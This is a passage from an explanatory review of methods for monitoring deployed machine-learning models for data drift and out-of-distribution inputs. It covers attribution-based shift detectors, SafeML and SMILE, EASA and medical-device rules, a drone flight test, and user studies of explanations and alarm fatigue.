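| All data up to each window | original forest | 2.7% | 2.9% | 3.0% | 2.9% |

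Fidelity fell by 9.1% between the first and last windows for the forest that was never retrained, and by 3.5% to 10.7% for forests retrained on a single window. Ozechi concludes that explanations lose fidelity under drift. But the forest trained on window 4 had its lowest fidelity on window 4 itself, where its training data and the new data were the same. The fall may therefore reflect something about the later transactions, such as scores that depend on more features at once. Forests retrained on all the data so far showed no overall decline.

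The evidence against reusing old explanations after retraining is clearer. When Ozechi applied the original forest's explanations to forests retrained on all data, the explanations had 72% to 77% of the effect of new ones. This gap did not widen over time, and the old explanations still had about 14 to 16 times the effect of randomly chosen features. An engineer who retrains a detector should therefore generate new explanations, although this result comes from one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method.

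Even a fresh list of five features explained only a small part of each decision. In the original forest, the top five accounted for 17% to 18% of the total attribution, and the rest was spread as widely as if it were divided evenly among more than 200 features. Replacing five features changed the score by only 3% to 4%, which may change the result in a borderline case but would rarely cause a clear anomaly to be classified as a normal transaction.

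## Can the tests be applied to explanations, or explanations be built from the tests?

In the methods described so far, a test detects a shift or anomaly and a separate method explains it. Researchers have also combined the two. Some calculate an attribution for each of a model's predictions and run a two-sample test on the attributions instead of the inputs. Others build an explanation method from the distances that such tests use.

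### Testing attributions

Suppose a model gives each image the score

f = 2 × brightness − sharpness

and ignores noise. In the reference data, the averages are 5 for brightness, 5 for sharpness and 1 for noise, so the average score is 5. If the averages serve as typical values, the Shapley value of each feature in a linear model is its weight times its deviation from the average. An image with brightness 7, sharpness 4 and noise 3 scores 10. Brightness receives 2 × 2 = 4, sharpness −1 × −1 = 1 and noise 0, which add up to the difference of 5.

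*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) bases a detector on two properties of these values. The values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so the distribution of predictions cannot change unless the joint distribution of the values also changes. A feature that the model ignores always receives a value of 0, so shifts in that feature do not trigger the detector.

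To use the detector, an engineer calculates the attributions for validation data, which the model has not trained on, and for the new data. The engineer then trains a domain classifier on half of these attributions and measures its AUROC on the other half. If the AUROC is clearly above 0.5, the classifier's weights show which features the model now uses differently.

Suppose every new image in the example is brighter by 1 and sharper by 2. The attributions change by +2 and −2, which cancel, so the score does not change. The table shows which changes a KS test can detect, given enough data, when applied to one feature or attribution at a time.

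| Change | Inputs | Outputs | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise increases | yes | no | no |
| Brightness rises by 1 and sharpness by 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Brightness and sharpness become correlated | no | yes | no |
| Same images, new correct labels | no | no | no |

In the third row, the distribution of each attribution stays the same. But if both features have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation rises from 0 to 0.8, the standard deviation of the score falls from 2.24 to 1.34, which a test on the outputs can detect. A linear domain classifier on the attributions would miss the change too, but a more flexible one could detect it. Mougan and colleagues use a linear model with correlated features as an example of a shift that individual attributions do reveal. They do so only if the engineer recalculates the Shapley values using the correlations in the new data, instead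 of keeping the reference data as the baseline.

Attributions cannot contain more information than the inputs, because a fixed model calculates them from the inputs. A test on attributions can still be more powerful if it leaves out irrelevant changes. For a linear model, a KS test on an attribution gives the same result as a KS test on the feature. But if the model uses only 4 of 32 features, a Bonferroni correction covers 4 tests instead of 32. With 1,000 reference inputs and 200 new ones, this lowers the threshold for the KS gap from 0.147 to 0.123.

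However, the monitor does not detect changes in anything the model ignores. An engineer checking whether a camera is still inside its operational design domain may need to know about the extra noise even if it has not affected any prediction.

### How well the detector works

In one simulation, Mougan and colleagues trained decision trees to predict the product of two independent features, then made the features slightly correlated. With 50,000 examples in each set, KS tests on the features gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. However, in theory each attribution here is half of the product that the model outputs, so a test on the outputs should have worked just as well.

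Two further experiments compared several methods. In the first, the correlation between two features gradually rose. In the second, a model that predicts income was trained only on white people's records, and the new data contained a growing share of people from another ethnic group. The table shows how closely each method's statistic followed the size of the shift, where 1 means it rose in exact proportion.

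| Method | Rising correlation | Growing share of a new group |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Wasserstein distance between outputs | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on outputs | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| KS test on outputs | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| KS test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Attributions did well in both experiments, but the Wasserstein distance between outputs did almost as well and is much simpler to calculate. Tests on the inputs failed only in the first experiment. The domain classifier for the attributions was a logistic regression. If the one for the inputs was also linear, it could not have detected a change in correlation alone, and a more flexible classifier might have done much better. The figures also don't measure false alarms or the smallest shift that each method can detect.

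The detector's advantage over a test on outputs is that it identifies which features contribute to a shift. For a model trained on Californian income data from 2014, the attributions changed least in California in 2018 and most in Puerto Rico, where place of birth contributed most to the change. A model trained for a different task on similar census data had a different ranking of features. A comparison of the inputs alone would have given the same ranking for both models.

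The result depends on the choice of model and classifier. When the new group appeared, attributions barely changed for decision trees with only one or two levels of splits, but they did change for more complex models. For one gradient-boosted model (a sum of many small trees), the detector's AUROC was 0.62 with logistic regression but only 0.52 with a decision tree, so a poorly chosen classifier can hide a shift. The experiments used only tabular data, and the method cannot predict whether accuracy has fallen.

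### Gradients as a representation

For images and text, where Shapley values are slow to calculate, Castle, Schwarzenberg and Pourvali, in *Detecting Covariate Drift with Explanations*, use gradient times input, which takes only one backward pass through the network:

φ(x) = (∂f/∂x) × x,

where f is the network's highest output and the multiplication is separate for each pixel. In the brightness example, the two attributions would be 2 × brightness and −sharpness, which differ from the Shapley values only by a constant. In a deep network, the gradient changes from input to input, and the attributions need not add up to the output.

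The team, from Lenovo and the German research centre DFKI, ran MMD tests on these attributions and on most of the representations from *Failing Loudly*. They used handwritten digits that they had slightly moved, rotated and resized, or altered to mislead the network, and film reviews with words changed to mislead a sentiment classifier. They repeated each test 15 times with samples of 10 to 1,000 inputs. Tests on the attributions generally needed about a tenth as many inputs as tests on the other representations to reach an average p-value below 0.05.

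The attack on the digits calculates its changes from the network's gradients, so it may have been unusually easy to detect from gradients. But the method also did best on the reviews and on the moved digits. Castle and colleagues altered every new input, so they did not test batches in which a fault affects only some inputs. An average p-value can also be a poor guide to power, because a few very high values can hide many detections.

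### When the most important features stay the same

A common way to summarise attributions is to average their absolute values and list the most important features. This discards much of the information that a test on the full distribution would use. If age used to lower everyone's risk score, by 3 points on average, and now raises everyone's score by 3 points on average, its average absolute attribution is still 3.

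*FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) tested such rankings on tabular data. It added random noise to the features or rescaled them by random factors, then checked how many of a model's top five features stayed the same. The table gives some of the results, with the model's own AUROC as the measure of performance.

| Data and model | Change | AUROC before | AUROC after | Top five kept | Kept in the same place |
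|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending, random forest | noise | 87.0% | 87.0% | 5 | 5 |
| Household spending, boosted trees | rescaling | 85.4% | 79.5% | 5 | 5 |
| Synthetic data, random forest | noise | 94.7% | 84.6% | 5 | 5 |
| Crime rates, boosted trees | noise | 89.4% | 89.2% | 5 | 4 |
| Crime rates, boosted trees | rescaling | 89.4% | 81.4% | 4 | 1 |

In the first row, a domain classifier detected the noise, but the model performed as well as before, so the unchanged ranking was not misleading. In the second and third rows, the ranking stayed the same while performance fell by 6 and 10 percentage points, so an engineer who took the stable ranking as evidence of a reliable model would have been wrong.

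The errors can also affect some groups more than others. On COMPAS, a set of US criminal justice records, Zafar and colleagues altered age and race. The model's false positive rate rose from 37.8% to 70.4% in the protected group and from 10.2% to 36.2% in the privileged group, while accuracy fell by only about 4 points in each. Age was not among the top five features before or after the change, so the list of top features did not reveal the problem.

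These results are evidence only against rankings. The team did not run the Explanation Shift Detector, which compares whole distributions. Their own framework, FMMO, adds three other signals: a drift detector for all features together, a performance estimate based on the model's confidence, and a single decision tree that imitates the model. It recommends an audit if any signal changes enough.

FMMO recommended an audit in all 22 combinations of data, model and change, even when performance hardly fell. Every trial included a shift, so its false alarm rate is unknown, and Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of too many alerts. The imitating tree is a likely source of false alarms. Its top five features changed in almost every trial, but FMMO trains a new tree on the new data, and two trees can differ considerably even when both samples come from the same distribution. With noise in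 German credit records, the random forest's AUROC stayed at 75.7%, yet only three of the tree's top five features kept their place.

### SafeML

*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) uses statistical distances to estimate whether a classifier is still accurate. During training, the monitor stores each feature's cumulative distribution for each class. In operation, it collects a batch of inputs, groups them by predicted class, and measures the distance between each feature's distribution in each group and the stored one. It can use the KS distance, the Wasserstein distance or several others.

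If the distances are small, the system continues. If they are slightly too large, the monitor collects more inputs and tries again. If they are much too large, the monitor hands control to a person or a backup system. A self-driving car, for example, could prompt the driver to take over.

Grouping by predicted class can reveal some of the model's errors. Suppose all cars in the reference data are shorter than 6 metres and all lorries are longer. If 10% of the vehicles that a network now classifies as cars are really lorries, then 10% of this group are longer than 6 metres, compared with none of the cars in the reference data. The KS distance and the group's error rate are both 0.10. The simplest version of SafeML uses the KS distance as an estimate of the error rate. But this works only if the misclassified inputs differ from the reference data for their predicted class on some feature. If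 the network had confused lorries with cars because the lorries were short, their lengths would have looked normal.

The paper's theoretical argument does not close this gap. It starts from a classifier that separates two classes with a threshold on one feature. If the classes are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − D), where D is the KS distance between them, so a larger distance means fewer errors. SafeML measures a different distance, between old and new inputs with the same predicted class, and assumes that a larger one means more errors. But a harmless change in lighting would increase this distance, and a new grading scale would change the correct labels while leaving the distance at zero.

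The first experiments used artificial data with two features. In the XOR dataset, each class occupies two opposite corners of a square. The table compares SafeML's estimates with the lowest accuracy in ten rounds of cross-validation.

| Classifier | Estimate from KS distance | Estimate from Anderson–Darling distance | Lowest true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 77% | 90% | 51% |
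| Nearest neighbours | 93% | 99% | 97% |
| Support vector machine | 93% | 99% | 98% |
| Random forest | 93% | 99% | 100% |

The estimates were close for the accurate classifiers but far too high for the linear one, and overestimating is the dangerous kind of error. In this dataset, each feature taken alone has the same distribution in both classes, so confusing the classes barely changes those distributions. The experiment also involved no shift, because all the data came from one source. It tested whether the distances reflect a classifier's ordinary accuracy, but not whether they follow a fall in accuracy after deployment.

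The team then used simulated network traffic that included cyberattacks. They compared the distances with the accuracy of several classifiers across 100 random splits of the data, and the KS, Kuiper and Wasserstein distances generally did best. They also reported correlations between the distances and the numbers assigned to the classes, but these correlations mean little because the attack types are numbered arbitrarily.

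SafeML measures the difference between two sets of data. It can show that the length of predicted cars has changed most, which may help an engineer find the cause. But like the methods for changed batches, it describes the inputs and does not show which features the network used. The 2020 paper has a section on explainable AI, in which a window of 1,500 inputs slides through network traffic and the distances rise when attacks begin. This shows when the traffic changed but not why the classifier made any particular decision. Aslansefat and colleagues call the section "just a hint for future works".

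### Choosing a batch size and a threshold

The original method left both the batch size and the alarm threshold to the user. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) chose the batch size by power analysis, which calculates how many inputs a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For classifiers trained on data from a driving simulator, the largest number needed was 91. They multiplied this by 1.3 as a safety margin and used batches of 120, or four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second. But power analysis usually assumes that inputs are independent, and consecutive video frames are not independent.

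To set the threshold, they measured the distance between the training data and misclassified test inputs. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the average KS distance was 0.083 for misclassified inputs and 0.019 for correctly classified ones. They started from the distance for misclassified inputs and raised the threshold in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation, counting correct and false alarms at each step. The distances grew with the number of inputs, so a threshold is valid only for the batch size used to set it.

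Failures were easier to detect here than they would be in practice, because a batch counted as a failure only if the model got all 120 inputs wrong, and as a success if it got at least 80% right. Even so, the balance of correct and false alarms was much worse for a simulated driver who ignored all traffic signs than for a moderate one.

For photographs of traffic signs, the monitor used features from the network's last layer instead of pixels, and a suitable threshold completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. Most of the errors came from one type of sign that Farhad and colleagues had left out of the training data, so the result mainly shows that SafeML can recognise a group of images from an unseen class.

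Later versions cover time series and models that predict numbers, according to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025). The threshold can also be adjusted automatically, but *Q-SafeML* (2025), which adapts the approach to quantum machine learning, still describes tuning it as a challenge.

### SMILE

SMILE uses the same distances to explain individual predictions. It is a variant of LIME, a widely used method that approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple one, called a surrogate. LIME creates many randomly altered copies of the input and obtains the model's prediction for each. It then fits a linear regression to these predictions, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses the coefficients as the attribution. Because the copies are random, repeating the procedure can produce a different explanation.

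Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE*, replace each point with a small cloud of points. SMILE generates further random copies around the original input and around each altered copy, averages the model's predictions within each cloud, and measures the Wasserstein distance W between the clouds. The weight of a copy is

w = exp(−W² / σ²),

where σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The last step is the same regression as in LIME.

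For a single feature, the new distance changes little, because the Wasserstein distance between two clouds of the same shape is the distance between their centres, which is what LIME would use. Averaging the model's output over each cloud matters more. Suppose the output jumps from 0 to 1 when a feature exceeds 5.2. Without averaging, copies at 5.1 and 5.3 receive 0 and 1, but with clouds that have a standard deviation of 0.2, they receive 0.31 and 0.69. The surrogate therefore depends less on which side of the jump a copy falls, but it also describes a smoother model than the real one.

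For images, SMILE and LIME both divide the picture into regions and create copies with some regions removed. LIME compares the lists of removed regions, while SMILE compares the images themselves, so the choice of distance can matter more in SMILE.

The evidence for SMILE comes from small demonstrations. In an example with a known answer, a model diagnosed an illness from fever and cough. SMILE and SHAP, a standard method for estimating Shapley values, gave positive attributions to both symptoms and none to an unrelated one, while LIME gave negative attributions to all three. Over 20 repeated explanations of an artificial function, SMILE and SHAP selected stable sets of features and LIME did not.

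Another experiment used a model designed to mislead explanation methods into attributing its predictions to an irrelevant feature. LIME gave this feature 99.6% of the total attribution, SMILE gave it 32.1% and SHAP gave it 24.9%. SHAP was therefore the most robust of the three, although the paper lists better performance than both LIME and SHAP among SMILE's capabilities.

The image comparison used only one photograph, of a dog. SMILE scored 0.58 and LIME 0.51 on a measure that rewards highlighting the dog and penalises highlighting the background. LIME scored slightly higher on a version that also counts the strength of the highlighting. SMILE took four to five minutes to explain the photograph, and LIME took about one.

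*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) lists more than a dozen variants of LIME, most of which change the surrogate or how copies are made rather than the distance. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) extends SMILE to language models. It measures the distance between two texts as the smallest total movement that turns one text's word embeddings into the other's, which is again a Wasserstein distance. *Geo-SMILE* (2026) applies SMILE to geographical data, with areas on a map as the features.

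SMILE grew out of SafeML, but it explains why a model gave a particular output for one input, even when nothing has shifted, rather than why SafeML raised an alarm. To explain an alarm about a single input, an engineer could give SMILE the monitor's anomaly score in place of the model's output, but the experiments in the 2023 paper do not cover this. SafeML's distances are harder to explain this way because each is computed over a whole batch of inputs.

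## What do aviation and medical monitors report, and what do regulators ask for?

Regulators are more concerned with what a monitor tracks, what it records and whom it notifies than with which statistical test it uses, which they rarely specify. European aviation guidance covers these points in detail but is not yet binding. Medical devices already have to meet binding requirements, which are much more general.

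### EASA's objectives for input monitoring

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, sets objectives for companies that want approval for a system. EASA says the paper is not definitive guidance, but may refer to it in an individual certification project.

A developer's test results support approval only for inputs like those in the tests. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, therefore calls a fit between the inputs and the expected distribution an "essential prerequisite" for performance guarantees. The concept paper places the check for this fit under explainability because the crew can be shown the result.

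| Objective | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate the level of confidence in the network's output |
| EXP-05 | Check that inputs are inside the ODD, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | Check that outputs are within specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Check that the confidence from EXP-04 is at the specified level |
| EXP-08 | Make the results of these three checks available for recording |
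| EXP-09 | Provide the data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and interacted with its user |

EXP-05 combines a range check, which needs only one input, with a distribution check, which usually needs many. Suppose a network's training images are spread evenly over altitudes from 20 to 50 metres, and an operator then always flies at 22 metres. Every image is within the range, but only 7% of the training images were taken at or below 22 metres, so the KS gap is 0.93. EASA's definition of the ODD also allows the limits on one parameter to depend on another. For example, a higher speed might be acceptable at a greater altitude, where the ground moves more slowly through the picture.

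The concept paper does not suggest a method, batch size or false alarm rate for EXP-05. Defining the ODD is also a separate task. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) developed a procedure for defining the ODD and applied it to a collision avoidance system. The resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use.

The confidence check in EXP-07 is no substitute for EXP-05, as the overconfident satellite networks described earlier showed.

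### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA distinguishes two audiences. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need to understand the network in depth, during development or after a flight. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff need to understand its results while they use it.

The recorded data serve the first audience in three ways. An airline can use them to check that its crews operate the system safely. The manufacturer can look for drift from the original assumptions about the ODD. After an accident, investigators can reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, but an airborne system needs crash-resistant memory for this. For routine monitoring, the records should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation, and the inputs during and, where possible, before it, so an alarm log with only p-values would not be enough.

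For the second audience, EASA asks for explanations that are clear, valid and relevant, meaning that they help the user judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. The level of detail should depend on the user's expertise and the time available. EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations in time-critical situations, so they can come afterwards. User training also provides what EASA calls "latent explainability". For example, a pilot who knows that a network learned only from daylight images can understand an alarm at dusk without a message about brightness.

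Two further objectives deal directly with alarms. EXP-18 calls for training and procedures for handling the results of ODD and confidence monitoring. EXP-19 calls for users to receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. The alarm might therefore give the pilot only the action to take, and engineers could analyse the cause later.

EASA doesn't say how a company should demonstrate that an explanation is valid (EXP-17). This is a significant gap because established tests of faithfulness can disagree about the same explanation. EASA also notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not increase the user's trust in the system. Lower trust is the right result in that case, but finding out whether people adjust their trust correctly requires experiments with users.

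### Flight tests of an ODD monitor

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested on a drone. The drone stood in for an air taxi, which must not land while people are on the landing site. A neural network processed images from a downward-facing camera to detect people, and eight sub-monitors checked the flight conditions and the images.

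| Sub-monitor | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Height above the ground, from satellite position and a terrain map | 20 to 50 metres |
| Speed | Speed of the drone | 0 to 10 metres per second |
| Camera angle | Tilt of the drone | −10° to +10° |
| Geofence | Position of the drone | Four overlapping areas of the airfield |
| Brightness | Average grey level | Fixed limits and training images |
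| Saturation | Average strength of colour | Fixed limits and training images |
| Entropy | Variety of grey levels, as a substitute for contrast | Fixed limits and training images |
| Edges | Share of pixels where brightness changes sharply | Fixed limits and training images |

The geofence partly serves to check the images, because trees, streets and houses outside the airfield would make the background less familiar to the network. The team based the ODD limits on the available training data and engineering judgement.

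The team considered two rules for checking the four image properties. The first rejects an image if the value of any one property is too rare in the training data, so the false alarms from the four checks add up. The second computes one Mahalanobis distance from all four properties, but an operator may then be unable to attribute a rejection to one property.

A safety switch treats the network's output as trustworthy only if neither the flight conditions nor the image properties trigger an alarm. The ground station received live video with a box around each detected person. The display also showed the number of people, the altitude, speed and camera angle, the geofence status and any images that might be out-of-distribution (OOD).

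With this design, most alarms need no separate explanation method. If the display shows an altitude of 80 metres and the limit is 50, the operator knows the cause and the remedy. But the monitor can only identify conditions its designers thought of. If people were lying down instead of standing, all eight measurements might stay normal even though the training data contained few such images.

The team flew the drone twelve times in October 2022, using mannequins instead of people, and recorded 6,993 images. They planned six of the flights to break at least one ODD limit, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45°. They labelled 587 randomly chosen images. Across all flights, 74% of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. Within the ODD, these figures rose to 96% and 87%.

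These results show that the ODD limits separate good conditions from bad ones, at least when the bad ones are extreme. An operator who rarely leaves the ODD would gain much less from the monitor. None of the flights had a planned altitude between 40 and 80 metres, so the tests don't show whether 50 metres is the right limit. They also don't show whether a warning would have reached a pilot in time, because the team calculated the improvement afterwards from recorded images.

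Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, so an absence of alarms does not mean the landing site is clear. Torens and colleagues expect that hovering above the site would give the network several chances to detect a person, since it processes up to 15 images per second. If its errors were independent, it would miss only about 0.2% of people across three images. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so the network is likely to miss the same person again in the next image.

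On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the images. The planned altitude, speed and camera angle were all within the ODD, so checking them could not reveal the fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy were similar for blurred and clear images. The edge measure separated the two groups completely, with values of at most 0.01 for blurred images and at least 0.1 for clear ones. A weaker blur would be harder to detect, and a different landscape might need a different threshold.

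The monitor was not connected to the autopilot. In the planned design, a warning light comes on when the system discards images, and a counter shows how many it has discarded in total and in the last 30 seconds. The pilot always sees the video and can look for people without the network's help. The team also suggests several warning levels before the drone leaves the ODD, to give the pilot more time.

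Torens and colleagues leave open whether the network may resume work once conditions return to normal. If it may not resume, briefly leaving the ODD disables it for the rest of the flight. If it may resume at once, control could switch back and forth near a limit. False detections of people are also a risk. An aircraft that cannot land needs a safe alternative, and repeated false detections could use them all up.

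The EU research project SAFEXPLAIN worked on similar supervision for trains, cars and spacecraft. The outputs listed in CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* include an architecture for supervising networks during operation and reusable safety designs for deep learning. One of the project's papers is about distinguishing deliberate attacks from natural sensor anomalies in object detection. An operator would need to know the difference because cleaning a lens, for example, would not stop an attack. Like DLR's monitor, these are research results and not approved products.

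### From guidance to aviation rules

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The 2024 concept paper covers the same two levels of AI.

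The proposal would formally add such requirements to aviation regulation, but it is not yet in force. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet issued its responses in September. EASA says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation regulations.

EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds more AI techniques and "advanced automation", where the human user may be elsewhere or absent. The 2024 issue already said that a fully autonomous system has no end user and so needs no end-user explanations. Engineers and investigators would still need the recorded data.

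EASA (2026) also suggested questions for other aviation authorities to ask, in a paper for a conference that September. They include how a company detects data drift after deployment, and whether the role it gives people is realistic in abnormal conditions. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### Medical devices

In the United States, medical device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also order further surveillance of certain devices. These duties apply to AI devices too, but they include no general requirement to monitor inputs. A shift may also go unreported because nobody recognises it as a malfunction. For example, if a new scanner causes a mammography system to recall a larger share of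 patients, each recall may still look reasonable.

FDA guidance is more specific but not binding. A draft from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers of AI devices plan how to monitor performance and changes in the input data after approval. US law also allows the FDA to approve certain future changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan could in principle cover choosing a new threshold for a new scanner, if the manufacturer had specified how to choose and test the threshold.

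The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on the performance and safety of each device throughout its lifetime, and to report serious incidents. A shift in the inputs is not in itself an incident and may be harmless, as in the study of chest X-rays during the pandemic.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice anomalies, and disregard or stop the system. The systems must also keep automatic logs. Providers must continue to collect and analyse performance data after a system goes on the market.

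Hospitals and other organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor its operation. If they control the input data, they must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act does not prescribe a two-sample test or any other method for this.

The information needed for monitoring may be split between the hospital, which knows that it has replaced a scanner, and the manufacturer, which has the reference data and knows how the threshold was chosen. The hospital would therefore need to tell the manufacturer about the change and report the recall rates before and after it.

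Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, as 2 December 2027. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation remains the main source of binding monitoring duties for medical AI in the EU.

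For aircraft, the AI Act's requirements will instead apply to manufacturers through the rules that EASA is now preparing, because Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation.

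## Do explanations help people respond to alarms?

Experiments can test whether explanations help users as EASA intends by measuring whether people like an explanation, whether they understand the alarm, whether they decide correctly, and how long they take. A radiologist may like a heatmap, learn from it that the scanner is new, and still rely on a score that the new scanner has distorted. Trust and satisfaction are easy to measure with questionnaires, but patients and passengers depend on correct, timely decisions. Understanding is the hardest outcome to measure, and the experiments below mostly have to infer it from people's decisions.

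### Experiments with security alerts

Intrusion detection software flags suspicious network traffic, and an analyst decides whether each alert is a real attack. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that chooses which data about an alert to show. Only one of the 13 participants had used intrusion detection software before. Each participant classified 12 alerts: four with all the data, four with only the assistant's selection, and four with the option of switching between the two. The assistant showed Shapley values as evidence for and against each type of attack, but never recommended an answer.

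| Average result | All data | Assistant's selection | Switching allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |
| Confidence in own answer | 79.9% | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Trust in the explanations (questionnaire) | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |
| Mental effort (questionnaire) | 3.53 | 3.36 | 3.88 |

Participants were faster and more often right with the assistant's selection than with all the data, but they trusted the explanations slightly less. If the study had measured only trust, showing all the data would have seemed better.

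The gain in accuracy was 11 more correct answers out of 52. Seven of these were for false alarms where the underlying classifier's prediction was uncertain, and each participant saw only one such alert per condition. The poor result with switching may be partly due to fatigue, because that condition always came last. Participants received explanations in every condition, so the experiment shows the benefit of selecting evidence but doesn't measure the benefit of explaining an alert.

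*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four kinds of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Participants classified 65% of simulated alerts correctly when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71% with a short text, 78% with a counterfactual, and 82% with a confidence bar they could expand to read the reasons. They were fastest with the short text, at 16.7 seconds per alert. Counterfactuals took 21.2 seconds and required the most mental effort.

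Novices tended to accept the text uncritically. The study's "trust calibration" score was highest for the expandable display, but it came from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, so it doesn't show whether they trusted it more when it was right. The study had no condition without an explanation, and Rajhans, who works for a security company, describes the resulting design advice as preliminary.

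### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

The best evidence comes from people doing tasks from their own jobs. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports one experiment with 48 Siemens factory workers, who looked for defects in electronic products, and another with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Everyone saw an AI score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the regions that influenced the score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items and the share of faultless items that people classified correctly.

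| Result | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps made no significant difference to speed in either experiment. They helped factory workers recognise both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Radiologists with heatmaps agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, but still did better overall because it was usually right. If the radiologists' rates of agreement stayed the same, heatmaps would increase the share of correct decisions as long as the AI was right on more than about 42% of images, which might not be the case after a severe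 shift.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of checking carefully oneself. The radiologists' results are consistent with it, and they show why an explanation of a network's prediction cannot replace an input monitor. If images from a new scanner lead the network to a wrong prediction, a heatmap can make that prediction more convincing.

None of these experiments involved a drift alarm about a whole batch of inputs, and only Senoner and colleagues tested solely people who do such tasks for a living. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says that few studies have examined how such displays affect security analysts' decisions. Research in real workplaces is also rare. One exception is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), for which two researchers worked as analysts in a university's security centre for 14 months and, in the last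 four, let their colleagues use an AI assistant on real alerts. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live use, and 45 had no formal evaluation.

### Why teams ignore drift alarms

Participants in an experiment have to respond to every alert, but operators at work can ignore alerts. With alarm fatigue, people respond less to alarms after they have seen too many. It is a long-standing problem in hospitals, where intensive care staff may face up to 1,000 alarms in a shift, according to *Weakly Supervised Classification of Vital Sign Alerts as Real or Artifact* (2022).

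Machine-learning teams have the same problem. Engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) said they had placed alarms on every feature and prediction. So many went off while the model was working well that people stopped responding and silenced them, which risked missing a real drop in performance. One engineer ignored most alarms and estimated that 90% "aren't immediate".

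*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industry and online retail. The practitioners could easily detect a change, but most groups struggled to tell a fault from a harmless change, since the numbers "naturally go up or down". One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed data-import setting. Its software recorded every settings change, but nobody had connected these records to the alarms.

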